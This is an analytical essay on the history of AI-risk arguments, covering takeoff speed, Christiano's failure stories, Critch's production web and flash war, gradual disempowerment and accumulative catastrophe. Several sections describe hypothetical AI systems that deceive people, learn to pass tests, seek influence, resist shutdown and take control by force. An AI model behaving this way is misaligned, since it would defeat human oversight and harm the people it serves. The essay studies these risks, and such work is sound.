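Ngo gave reasons for each step that do not depend on a sudden jump. He expected AIs to pursue goals because many kinds of training reward it, and expected some of those goals to grow in scope when the AIs applied them to new situations. He expected the goals to be wrong because human desires are complicated and developers lack adequate tools for shaping what AIs want. He considered takeoff speed only at the last step, as one of several things that affect how likely AIs are to gain control, along with how well people understand the systems, how tightly people restrict them and how well people cooperate with each other.

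Adamczewski credited Katja Grace of AI Impacts, along with Christiano, with promoting a version of the argument without a sudden jump. AI Impacts later published a list of ten arguments for existential risk from AI that treats speed and misalignment separately. In one, people will build competent AI agents without working out how to give them compatible goals, and these agents will then control the future. In another, AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand over most decisions and lose control. In a third, events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. Someone who rejects the argument about speed can still accept either of the others.

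The list also gives counterarguments. People already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and it has not disempowered them. They also deal with companies that are more competent than any individual, partly by making the companies compete for customers, and might do the same with AIs. The point about competition is a better reply to the argument about handing over decisions than to Christiano's stories, because customers in those stories reward whichever system is best at appearing trustworthy.

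### Can people fix the faults in time?

The most obvious objection, which Garfinkel makes, is that gradual progress gives people time to find and fix misalignment while systems are still weak. Shah himself made a strong case for this. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future. His main reason was that takeoff would probably be gradual, so AI would fail in smaller ways before it could fail catastrophically. He expected researchers to respond by fixing the underlying problems instead of patching over them.

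Shah's example was fairness. When people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, many researchers started working on the problem. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. He also expected that any route to extinction would almost certainly involve AI deceiving people. Like Garfinkel, he expected somebody to catch a weaker system doing this first.

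A month earlier, though, Shah had written that he was not satisfied with the answer that people would fix misalignment early. He was the commenter on Adamczewski's post who thought an early fault might be obvious but still hard to fix, while the system was "aligned enough" to be useful. The fairness example supports this point too, since companies kept using systems they knew were faulty.

To see how this could go wrong, suppose that a system earns its owner $10 billion a year and has a known fault that costs $1 billion a year. The owner would lose $9 billion a year by withdrawing it, so the system stays in use. If both figures double every year, the owner's reason to keep it grows stronger each year. If the fault then causes an irreversible disaster, the visible costs will never have justified withdrawing the system beforehand. The owner's incentive to pay for a proper fix also grows, which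 is why Shah's optimism is reasonable when a fix exists.

Gradual progress gives people more attempts at fixing AI systems, but it doesn't give them a better measure of success, and trial and error corrects only the faults they can measure. Christiano's first story is about faults they can't measure. If a police force uses AI to reduce complaints, for example, complaints will fall, and this will look like success even if people are no safer. In his story about influence-seeking systems, testing makes things worse if it teaches the systems to pass tests.

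In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett defended early correction using the example of GPT-4, which he considered easy to align. He argued that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to judge whether an AI slightly smarter than they are is behaving badly, and train it accordingly. They could then use that AI to help with the next one. Christiano's example of Bob is an exception, because it is hard to judge whether advice about an election was good even after taking it. Whether Barnett's method works therefore depends on how many important tasks are like proving a theorem, where checking is much easier than producing, and how many are like advising Bob.

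In his newsletter, Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarised conversations with four optimistic researchers, including himself, who all thought sudden jumps in AI progress were relatively unlikely. In the discussion below it, Shah said that a week of talking mostly to governance researchers had made him less optimistic about overcoming races between developers, though he was still broadly optimistic. Races matter to his argument because they leave developers less time to find a proper fix.

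His 90% figure also covers only extinction caused by AIs that work against people. In the same interview he mentioned a route without deception, in which people slowly cede power to AIs that do things better, until the AIs run the whole economy and people have little say in it. He accepted that this could be an existential catastrophe but did not include it in the estimate.

### Did the priority stay the same?

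Christiano, Shah and Ngo all thought misalignment was worth working on without relying on a sudden takeoff. This is the strongest objection to the idea that takeoff beliefs explain why AI safety put misalignment first. Other people may still have relied on a sudden takeoff, and the idea of one may have first drawn attention to misalignment.

It is less clear that these researchers gave up the premise. Christiano said that none of the concerns in his post were new, and AI Impacts cites a 2014 text by him for the argument about handing over decisions. It cites *Superintelligence* for the argument about competent agents with the wrong goals. However, one of the list's compilers was only about 80% sure that each person cited endorsed the argument attributed to them. If the citations are right, the case without a jump is about as old as the famous case with one, and the later writing partly changed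 the emphasis.

These texts are also better evidence that people stayed worried about misalignment than that they ranked it above all other dangers. Christiano described what would happen if intent alignment failed, but did not compare this with other dangers. When Dai listed several, such as groups of humans using AI to build terrible "utopias" in space, Christiano replied that they were different problems. Shah said the argument that motivated him most was that AI would have a huge impact and that it was worth making that impact good. He thought risks other than misalignment deserved more investigation but had "no idea" how likely they were, so his focus on alignment did not come from a careful comparison.

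The word "misalignment" may also cover more than it used to. In the story about measurable goals, no single system or person is to blame. Each company or police force uses AI to improve its chosen figure, and any that stop lose out to competitors. A more careful engineer would make almost no difference, so the story passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause. Christiano compared its early stages to corporate lobbying and has described competitive pressure as, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. Whether such systems are misaligned depends on whether their makers "intended" to improve the figure or the thing it was supposed to measure.

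Dai and Christiano could not easily agree on the boundary of intent alignment either. Christiano treated AI propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane as a separate problem, while Dai thought it looked like an extreme case of getting what people can measure.

The influence-seeking story stays much closer to the original worry. One reviewer of the post described it as the classic treacherous turn, happening piecemeal across many systems. Shulman complained that readers came away thinking no robot armies were involved, and Christiano agreed that AI control of military force was a central example of what he meant by influence. He also admitted that the story about measurable goals was misleading about how long events would take, and that the slow decline might look brief to an outsider. Even in that story, he expected AIs to take over by force soon after people lost control, perhaps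 within about a year, so it would probably end in something like the older catastrophe.

Someone who puts misalignment first because of the whimper scenario may worry about much the same events as someone who puts gradual disempowerment first, but they would respond differently. The first would look for ways to train AI on goals that are hard to measure, while the second might try to keep people involved in decisions that AI could make more cheaply.

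## Risk scenarios with many actors and no single winner

From 2019 onwards, several authors wrote risk scenarios in which competition pushes people to hand over decisions that AI can make more cheaply. This could be a problem even if every AI system does what its owner wants. If takeoff speed explains the change in priorities, these scenarios should make sense only, or mainly, if takeoff is continuous. Otherwise, people could have taken them seriously while still expecting a fast takeoff.

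### Dangers that come from the situation

In their 2019 essay on structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked how AI changes the situations in which people make decisions, and how those situations affect what people do with AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example of AI changing a situation was nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power feels fairly safe if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back. AI that processed data from many sources might let a rival track its submarines and missiles closely enough to destroy them. A government that feared this would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A resulting war might not involve any AI weapons, and the AI that made it more likely would have worked as designed. They expected similar trouble in cyber operations if AI helps attackers more than defenders, because each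 state would then want to get inside its rivals' networks first.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash as an example of how a situation can change what people do with AI. They thought such pressures were harder to remove between countries than within one, because a legislature can impose the same safety rules on every carmaker but no authority can do that to states. They quoted Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

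The deterrence example fits a continuous takeoff well, because weaker AI has to upset the balance of power before any decisive system arrives. But it doesn't need a takeoff at all, since an AI that could only find submarines would be enough. The pressure to cut corners doesn't depend on takeoff speed either. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention takeoff. They were responding to a wave of government policies on AI, and wanted social scientists and historians to help shape those policies.

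Dafoe's 2020 essay on AI governance came closer to offering a different picture of advanced AI. Alongside the superintelligence perspective, he described an ecology of many AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies, which could outperform people at important tasks without any one of them dominating. He also described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose effects spread through the economy, politics and war. He thought competition could erode other things people value besides safety. If companies cut corners on safety because it slows them down, they have the same reason to give up anything else that does.

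General-purpose technologies have usually taken decades to spread, so viewing AI as one is hard to reconcile with a fast takeoff. But an ecology of AI systems could grow at any speed, as long as no system gets far ahead of the others.

### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or system is the cause. Most are versions of a story about a *production web*.

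In the story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build assistants that study a company's finances and internal communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do nearly all of their work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so almost every industry automates management, sometimes including the chief executive. The most automated companies negotiate faster, and those in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they no longer need anything from companies outside their group. One of them then develops an assistant that can write software, including better management assistants. Within a few years, most of these companies lay off their human workers with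 generous severance packages and replace them with software and robots.

Customers enjoy a flood of cheap goods. Banks run by people are too slow for the web of companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Nobody can bring a legal case, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their survival, the facilities are well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer have to please anybody, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

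Critch then told the story again with the details changed.

| Version | What starts the automation | What banks and governments do | Time until people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software that replaces managers | Companies abandon the banks, and auditors can't follow | Years |
| 1b | Software that replaces engineers | Same as 1a | Years |
| 1c | Software that replaces managers | Banks automate too, and countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind | Years |
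| 1d | Open-source software that bargains on its own | Governments respond slowly, because the changes look beneficial | One to two years |

He called the common pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process* and illustrated it with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one friend, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one friend away from the restaurant than persuading that friend alone. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It removes slower ways of producing, including people, regardless of whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop it, because another company would take its place. *Clarifications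 about structural risk from AI* treats this as essentially the same idea as a structural cause.

Critch sorted takeoffs by speed and by whether they end with one power or several. He put the first three production webs under slow takeoffs with several powers, and version 1d under fast ones. In that version, a company releases bargaining software on the first day, and anyone can use it to set up an automated organisation that makes deals for profit. Dozens of these organisations exist by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and at the end of the first year their robots are building 100,000 free houses a day. Early in the second year, three of them begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

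His other fast story is a *flash war*. Two countries each build an AI system that watches the other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation to deter an attack. One system malfunctions, reports an attack that isn't happening, and sets off a war that kills everyone. In one version the systems fire automatically, and in another they misinform officials with orders to retaliate. Critch accepted that one could call this an accident and that better detectors would help, but thought the policy of deterring threats with threats was also an essential cause.

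Critch asked readers not to focus on how fast the technology takes off, because the structure of a situation can produce these processes whether its actors are fast or slow. This counts against a simple version of the explanation from takeoff speed, since he could worry about many actors without taking a position on speed. He still thought speed affects the odds, because a slow war gives people more chances to make peace.

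The fast production web depends on an assumption about leads, because even a short head start can be a large advantage in a fast takeoff. In Critch's story, the first company gives its software away, so many organisations start almost together. When one of the three factory-building organisations pulls ahead, it agrees to divide the Earth with the other two instead of fighting them. The story therefore works even if capabilities grow fast, as long as they also spread quickly.

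In the discussion below the post, he gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would race to the bottom on control of AI until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. He had rejected the single-winner scenario, and his priorities did not follow directly from a view about speed. Beliefs about speed could still have mattered indirectly, because a slower takeoff makes a single winner less likely.

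### What if every company's AI is aligned?

The longest argument in the comments on Critch's post was about whether the production web needs a new explanation. Christiano said that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could. He asked when such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. If food and oxygen were running out, he argued, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as the machines in the story work to secure electricity. If the board was confused, an aligned chief executive could explain what was happening. Another commenter thought the stories described ordinary misalignment repeated in many companies.

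Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. The company drifts away from what the board members want, even though each step follows their instructions.

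Critch thought it dangerous to treat almost perfect alignment as perfect. He gave the example that $1^{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$, while $0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000}$ is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The comparison applies only if small errors compound. They would shrink instead if a well-aligned system helped its owners find and correct them, but Critch doubted that this would happen reliably.

Christiano did not accept that such a system was nearly aligned. To him, an AI that keeps its owners satisfied with each decision while it moves further from what they really want is a standard case of misalignment. A third participant suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work the meetings would take. If a few people could check the system in a couple of days, competition would be the main cause of the disaster, because the boards would be skipping a small amount of work. If checking took a large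 fraction of the effort of training the system, the main problem would be that nobody knew how to align it properly.

They also disagreed about how much it costs to keep human values in a competitive economy. Critch expected organisations that care only about growth to outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano answered with savings rates. Suppose that a group's wealth grows in proportion to the share of its income that it saves. If the group saves a share $s$, the world on average saves $\bar{s}$, and the world economy has grown by a factor $G$, then the group's share of world wealth has changed by a factor of

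$$G^{\,s/\bar{s}\,-\,1}.$$

In Christiano's example, the average savings rate is 99%, one group saves 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. He estimated that the group would lose about half its share, but the formula gives only 31%, which helps his case. A group that saved 50%, however, would keep only about 1% of its original share. Christiano's argument therefore depends on his belief that looking after people would take a very small part of a much larger economy. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could be a large advantage early in a takeoff.

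Critch also suggested that organisations with the simple goal of expanding production would cooperate unusually well with each other. Christiano asked why they would, since an American widget-maker that gave its methods to Chinese widget-makers would lose money and be driven out by competition. Critch had not explained how they would cooperate despite this, which is probably the weakest point in his account.

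Carl Shulman focused on what governments would do. The United States and its allies then had an economy of more than $40 trillion, and China had one of more than $14 trillion. He argued that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell them where the race was heading, and there were few enough governments involved to reach a deal. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms and countries match the superpowers before anyone stopped them. Another commenter imagined leaders who trust AI to run their defences because it is good at other things, and learn too late that it is bad at bargaining. Shulman doubted that people would give irreversible control to systems that could not even forecast such a risk.

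Critch's production web scenario does require AI systems that fail their owners, and competition explains why the owners put up with it. Someone could therefore reduce the risk by making either alignment or agreements between competitors easier. Critch expected companies to work on alignment for commercial reasons and thought an extra researcher would do more good working on bargaining and cooperation. Christiano thought alignment was still the easiest place to make progress. Neither gave takeoff speed as his reason.

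### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made a broader argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper later accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML. They ask why institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more. Economies, cultures and states have always needed people's work and thought, so they could not neglect people too badly without failing. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

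In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce coffee because people want it and can pay for it, mainly with money they earn by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, they may have no other work to move on to. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to companies that don't, and people might stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. In one simplified model, wages rise during the first stage of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so wages could rise even while people were losing their place in the economy.

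Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but lose influence, and *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. To illustrate the first with invented numbers, suppose that people direct 95% of the economy and AI systems direct 5%. If the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 30%, the human part is 80% larger after twenty years but makes up only 15% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems would by then compete with people for land, energy and raw materials.

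On culture, they argue that ideas spread from person to person, and that an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which has limited the damage. If AI systems can create, pass on and consume ideas, a harmful ideology no longer needs healthy human followers. Their early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce the same personality in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so this is weak evidence that culture can run without people.

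States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI companies replace taxes on workers. A government with AI police and soldiers would also have less reason to fear mutiny or revolution, and its laws might become too complicated for citizens to understand without AI.

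Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct each other. If AI companies took most of the income, the state could tax them and pay everyone a living allowance, but citizens would then depend on the state just when it no longer depended on them. If the state protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they read and believe. Meanwhile, the companies could use their wealth to influence both laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as tracking AI's share of the economy and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

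"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance and without any scheming by AI systems. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but it could still hold if one happened, as long as no system took over first. In the invented example, if the AI part of the economy tripled every year instead of growing by 30%, people would direct only about 8% of the whole economy after five years. The result would be much the same as with slower growth, but people would have far less time to respond. The paper quotes a 2024 statement in which Critch gave a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He expected most of this risk between 2030 and 2040, so "gradual" may mean only a few years.

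Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because companies and governments would still have reasons to push people aside. Christiano's question to Critch applies here too. If the systems obey their owners, the owners still have a great deal of influence, and the outcome looks more like power concentration than the disempowerment of everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to oversee it. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite their strong starting position. But the entrepreneurs were people, so the example shows only that one group of owners can lose its influence, not that all owners can.

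### Damage that adds up

Kasirzadeh had contrasted two routes to catastrophe a year earlier. In the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligence causes one abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compared this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm by itself.

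On the decisive route, the trouble starts with one system, reaches almost every part of society and keeps accelerating. On the accumulative route, it starts in many places, spreads through particular connections, and sometimes eases before it gets worse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices give criminals a way into critical networks, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts cannot organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

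This scenario does not require AI far beyond human ability, and some of its parts resemble existing problems. It could happen during a continuous takeoff or without any takeoff, though a fast takeoff would probably interrupt it. It also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence while the economy may grow and public services may work well. Because relative disempowerment might look like prosperity, its warning signs could be harder to see than those of a weakening society, which should show visible damage.

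Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replied that today's societies are much more closely connected, and pointed to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that damage can spread everywhere, but most economies recovered within a few years. She would need another reason to think that societies could not recover from an AI-driven collapse, and the most plausible one is the wars at the end of her scenario.

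### Would people resist?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual loss of control as one route to catastrophe, and classifies it as unintentional and involving many AI systems. Its definition is close to Kasirzadeh's, which also ends with a critical event. The route comes from a gradual disempowerment scenario in which AI becomes widespread, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to live. Focusing on lost income makes the risk easier to analyse, but drops the most distinctive part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A guaranteed income would largely solve the problem of lost wages, but they worry about what happens to citizens who depend on a state that doesn't need them.

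The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He argued that reactions to AI in their scenarios only make matters worse. He expected some reactions to slow AI down, because people organise, governments change course and countries adopt technology at different rates. He borrowed the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

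Jedlička also argued that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If enough customers think a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom might strike, riot or vote for a ban before it has done either. He called this a *social singularity*, a sudden change in society caused by expecting a technological singularity.

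The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and much of their argument about the economy, culture and the state answers that question. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. But neither scenario gives much weight to the chance that opponents win, and Jedlička is right that opponents have sometimes changed how societies use a technology. He doesn't show that they would win this time, and a country that restricted AI would still face rivals that did not.

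Takeoff speed matters more to his objection than to the scenarios he criticises. Protest movements, elections and treaties take years, so opponents have many chances to change the course of a process that lasts decades, but very few if it lasts three years.

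## Who wrote the new scenarios, and when

The takeoff-speed explanation predicts that insiders wrote most of the scenarios with many actors, while the rival account predicts that new entrants did. Publication dates and the writers' careers allow a rough test.

The test also needs a few less well-known texts. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, summarised a longer work on the separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe, each sufficient on its own. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of superintelligence typically picture a single mind pursuing a goal, and proposed thinking of advanced AI as a comprehensive set of services. In 2020 Critch and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger wrote ARCHES, a research agenda that covers, among other topics, what could go wrong when many AI systems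 interact. In 2025 the computer scientist Lewis Hammond and more than forty co-authors published a report on such interactions. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, from the same year, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that no longer need people's work will lose their reason to look after them.

The table applies the insider rule to thirteen texts. A text with several authors takes the status of its first author, and authors with no known early work count as entrants. "Secondary" in the fourth column means the author discusses the speed or smoothness of progress but bases the argument on something else.

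| Date | Text | First public work on AI risk, and training | Role of takeoff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2018 | Sotala, *Disjunctive Scenarios* | By 2012; cognitive science | Secondary | Insider |
| Feb 2018 | Christiano, *Takeoff speeds* | 2010; computer science | Main | Insider |
| Jan 2019 | Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence* | 1986; engineering | Secondary | Insider |
| Feb 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe, on structural risk | 2016 (Dafoe); political science | None | Entrant |
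| Mar 2019 | Christiano, *What failure looks like* | 2010; computer science | Secondary | Insider |
| May 2020 | Critch and Krueger, ARCHES | 2016 (Critch); mathematics | None | Entrant |
| Mar 2021 | Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | 2016; mathematics | Secondary | Insider |
| Jun 2023 | Critch and Russell, *TASRA* | 2016 (Critch); mathematics | None | Insider |
| Jan 2024 | Kasirzadeh, on accumulative risk | 2020s; philosophy | Secondary | Entrant |
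| Jan 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* | 2018 (Kulveit); physics | Secondary | Insider |
| Feb 2025 | Hammond and colleagues, on multi-agent risks | 2020s; computer science | None | Entrant |
| Apr 2025 | Drago and Laine, *The Intelligence Curse* | 2020s; politics and computer science | None | Entrant |
| Aug 2026 | Jedlička, on social singularity | 2020s; philosophy | None | Entrant |

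Jedlička is mainly a critic of the scenarios, but he also offers his own account of how events might go.

Insiders wrote five of the seven texts from before 2023, and two of the six since. This looks like a change from veterans to newcomers, but thirteen texts are too few to be sure. If the seven insider labels fell on the thirteen texts at random, the chance that the earlier group would get at least five of them is

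$$\frac{\binom{7}{5}\binom{6}{2}+\binom{7}{6}\binom{6}{1}+\binom{7}{7}\binom{6}{0}}{\binom{13}{7}} = \frac{315+42+1}{1716} \approx 21\%.$$

The share of scenarios we should expect insiders to write also depends on how fast the field grows. If the number of people publishing on AI risk grows by a fraction $g$ each year and nobody leaves, the share with at least five years' experience is $(1+g)^{-5}$. With growth of 25% a year, that share is 33%, so two insiders in six is about what we would expect if insiders and newcomers were equally likely to write a scenario. Insiders wrote 71% of the earlier texts, which would match their share of the field if it grew only about 7% a year. The field probably grew faster than that in the 2010s, in which case insiders wrote more than their share of the early scenarios. This gives some support to the explanation from takeoff speed, which requires insiders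 to have led the way.

The rule is crude in borderline cases. Critch's first paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, dates from early 2016, so he counts as an entrant when he wrote ARCHES in May 2020 and as an insider when he told the production web story ten months later. Counting him as an insider both times gives six insiders out of seven in the earlier group. Christiano counts as an insider in February 2018 only because of his 2010 LessWrong post about confining an "unfriendly" AI.

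Co-authorship makes the rule harder to apply. Kulveit had written about alignment since 2018, but he and Raymond Douglas contributed equally to "Gradual Disempowerment", so how the rule classifies the paper partly depends on whose name they put first. Hammond's co-authors include both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, whom the rule puts on opposite sides.

The counts also depend on which texts are included, though a few obvious additions would not change the pattern. Adding Dafoe's 2020 essay on AI governance would make insiders five of eight in the earlier group. Adding Dan Hendrycks's 2023 paper, which argues that evolutionary pressure will favour selfish AIs, would make them two of seven in the later group.

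Only *Takeoff speeds* argues mainly from takeoff, and it is not a scenario with many actors. Takeoff is secondary in six of the other texts and plays no part in the remaining six. Kulveit and colleagues' argument, for example, works with or without a jump, so it doesn't show that they had stopped expecting one.

### Did insiders change their minds?

None of the insiders in the table says, in the text listed there, that they once expected a sudden takeoff and then changed their mind. Critch seems the most likely to have done so, since he used to be a research fellow at MIRI. He lists reducing race dynamics between companies and nations among his research interests on his LessWrong profile, but does not say whether a change of view about takeoff led him to that interest.

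Drexler is another possible case. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he warned that the first state to build machines that assemble things atom by atom might quickly create a decisive military force. By 2019 he was describing a world of many AI services. But his early warning was mainly about nanotechnology, and in his 2019 report he blames the way researchers model AI, rather than a mistake about speed.

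There is better evidence that readers changed their minds. When Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, he remarked that much of the safety community seemed to expect a fast takeoff. On LessWrong, one reader said the essay had moved them towards expecting a continuous takeoff. The section on chimpanzees influenced them most, because they hadn't noticed how little evolution had been selecting chimpanzees for general intelligence. Another found Christiano's case more convincing than they had usually found Hanson's. A later commenter recommended the essay and said its arguments had significantly shifted many people's opinions.

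The shift was partly a change in what people took "slow" to mean. The reader who had moved towards continuity used to think slow takeoff underestimated how much AI could do. Another had usually heard the term used to imply, vaguely, that existing institutions would cope. Christiano separated the claim that takeoff would be gradual from the claim that it would be safe, so people could accept a continuous takeoff and still fear AI. Some of them may have changed what they called their view more than what they expected to happen.

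One reader moved the other way. They already knew Christiano's basic view and had expected a carefully written essay by him to be more convincing than it was. They cited conservation of expected evidence, the rule that the average of your possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal your present belief. Suppose that a reader gives continuous takeoff a 50% chance. They think there is an 80% chance that the essay will be strong, in which case they will go up to 55%. The other possibility must then take them down to 30%, since

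$$0.8 \times 55\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 50\%.$$

Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them half the time when they hear his arguments. That isn't quite right, because the reader in this example moves towards him 80% of the time, but by much less than they move away the other 20%. Still, people who already knew his view had less reason to move towards it than people meeting it for the first time. So the essay could persuade many outsiders and new readers without having much effect on his closest colleagues.

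In 2020, a LessWrong commenter had the impression that researchers had become more optimistic since *Superintelligence*, partly because more of them seemed to accept continuous takeoff. Many researchers the commenter had talked to were skeptical that one project would leap ahead of the rest of the world, though some still thought a fast takeoff likely. The philosopher Will MacAskill also said in a podcast interview that arguments for AI risk had moved away from a single self-improving system.

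The 2020 commenter is also a rare example of the whole pattern the explanation predicts. They found continuous takeoff persuasive, doubted the traditional arguments for misalignment, and expected drifting values and competition to do more than technical errors to ruin the long-term future. But takeoff was only part of the explanation even here, because they also doubted early alignment work on the separate grounds that nobody can make a system safe without knowing how it will be built.

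All of this testimony comes from people who chose to comment on a forum. People whose minds the essay didn't change had less reason to comment, and the commenters could only guess what other researchers thought. The comments are good evidence that some people changed their minds, but weak evidence of how many.

### Insiders who had expected gradual change for years

In May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* came out, Christiano was already writing about the long-term effects of who holds resources when AI arrives. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014), he wrote that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had only a small or unpredictable effect on today's world. But he thought there was a good chance that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI would have very long-lasting consequences. This is close to the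 later worry about power concentration, and it makes most sense if several owners still hold resources when powerful AI arrives.

That August, Christiano predicted in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014) that growth would speed up by at least a factor of ten, that wages would probably fall to very low levels, and that human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future. The first prediction reappears in *Takeoff speeds*, and the third in *What failure looks like*. Between 2014 and 2019, at least in public, he developed views he already held rather than moving from sudden to continuous takeoff.

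Christiano became much more influential after 2014, when he was still a graduate student writing a blog. According to AXRP, he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. Astral Codex Ten describes the "gradualist torch" as passing from Hanson to him. Christiano thought that many of Hanson's detailed claims were wrong and distracted from the best argument for continuity. He could therefore present a gradualist view to alignment researchers without the claims that made Hanson easy to dismiss, such as the prediction that scanned human brains would come first. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls his answer about chimpanzees influential but criticises it.

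Gradualism became more popular partly because Christiano, an insider who had long held the view, gained a larger audience. This part of the growth didn't come from veterans changing their minds or newcomers replacing them, though some of the people around Christiano did change their views.

Others also expected a gradual takeoff early on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* is dated 14 May 2014, the same day as Christiano's essay on wealth. Its writer expects a "soft takeoff", in which many sectors of society adapt together, but does not rule out one project suddenly pulling ahead. The writer revised the essay until January 2019, so the sentence about soft takeoff could be newer than 2014. Sotala also discussed soft and collective takeoffs in 2017, before Christiano's essay on takeoff appeared.

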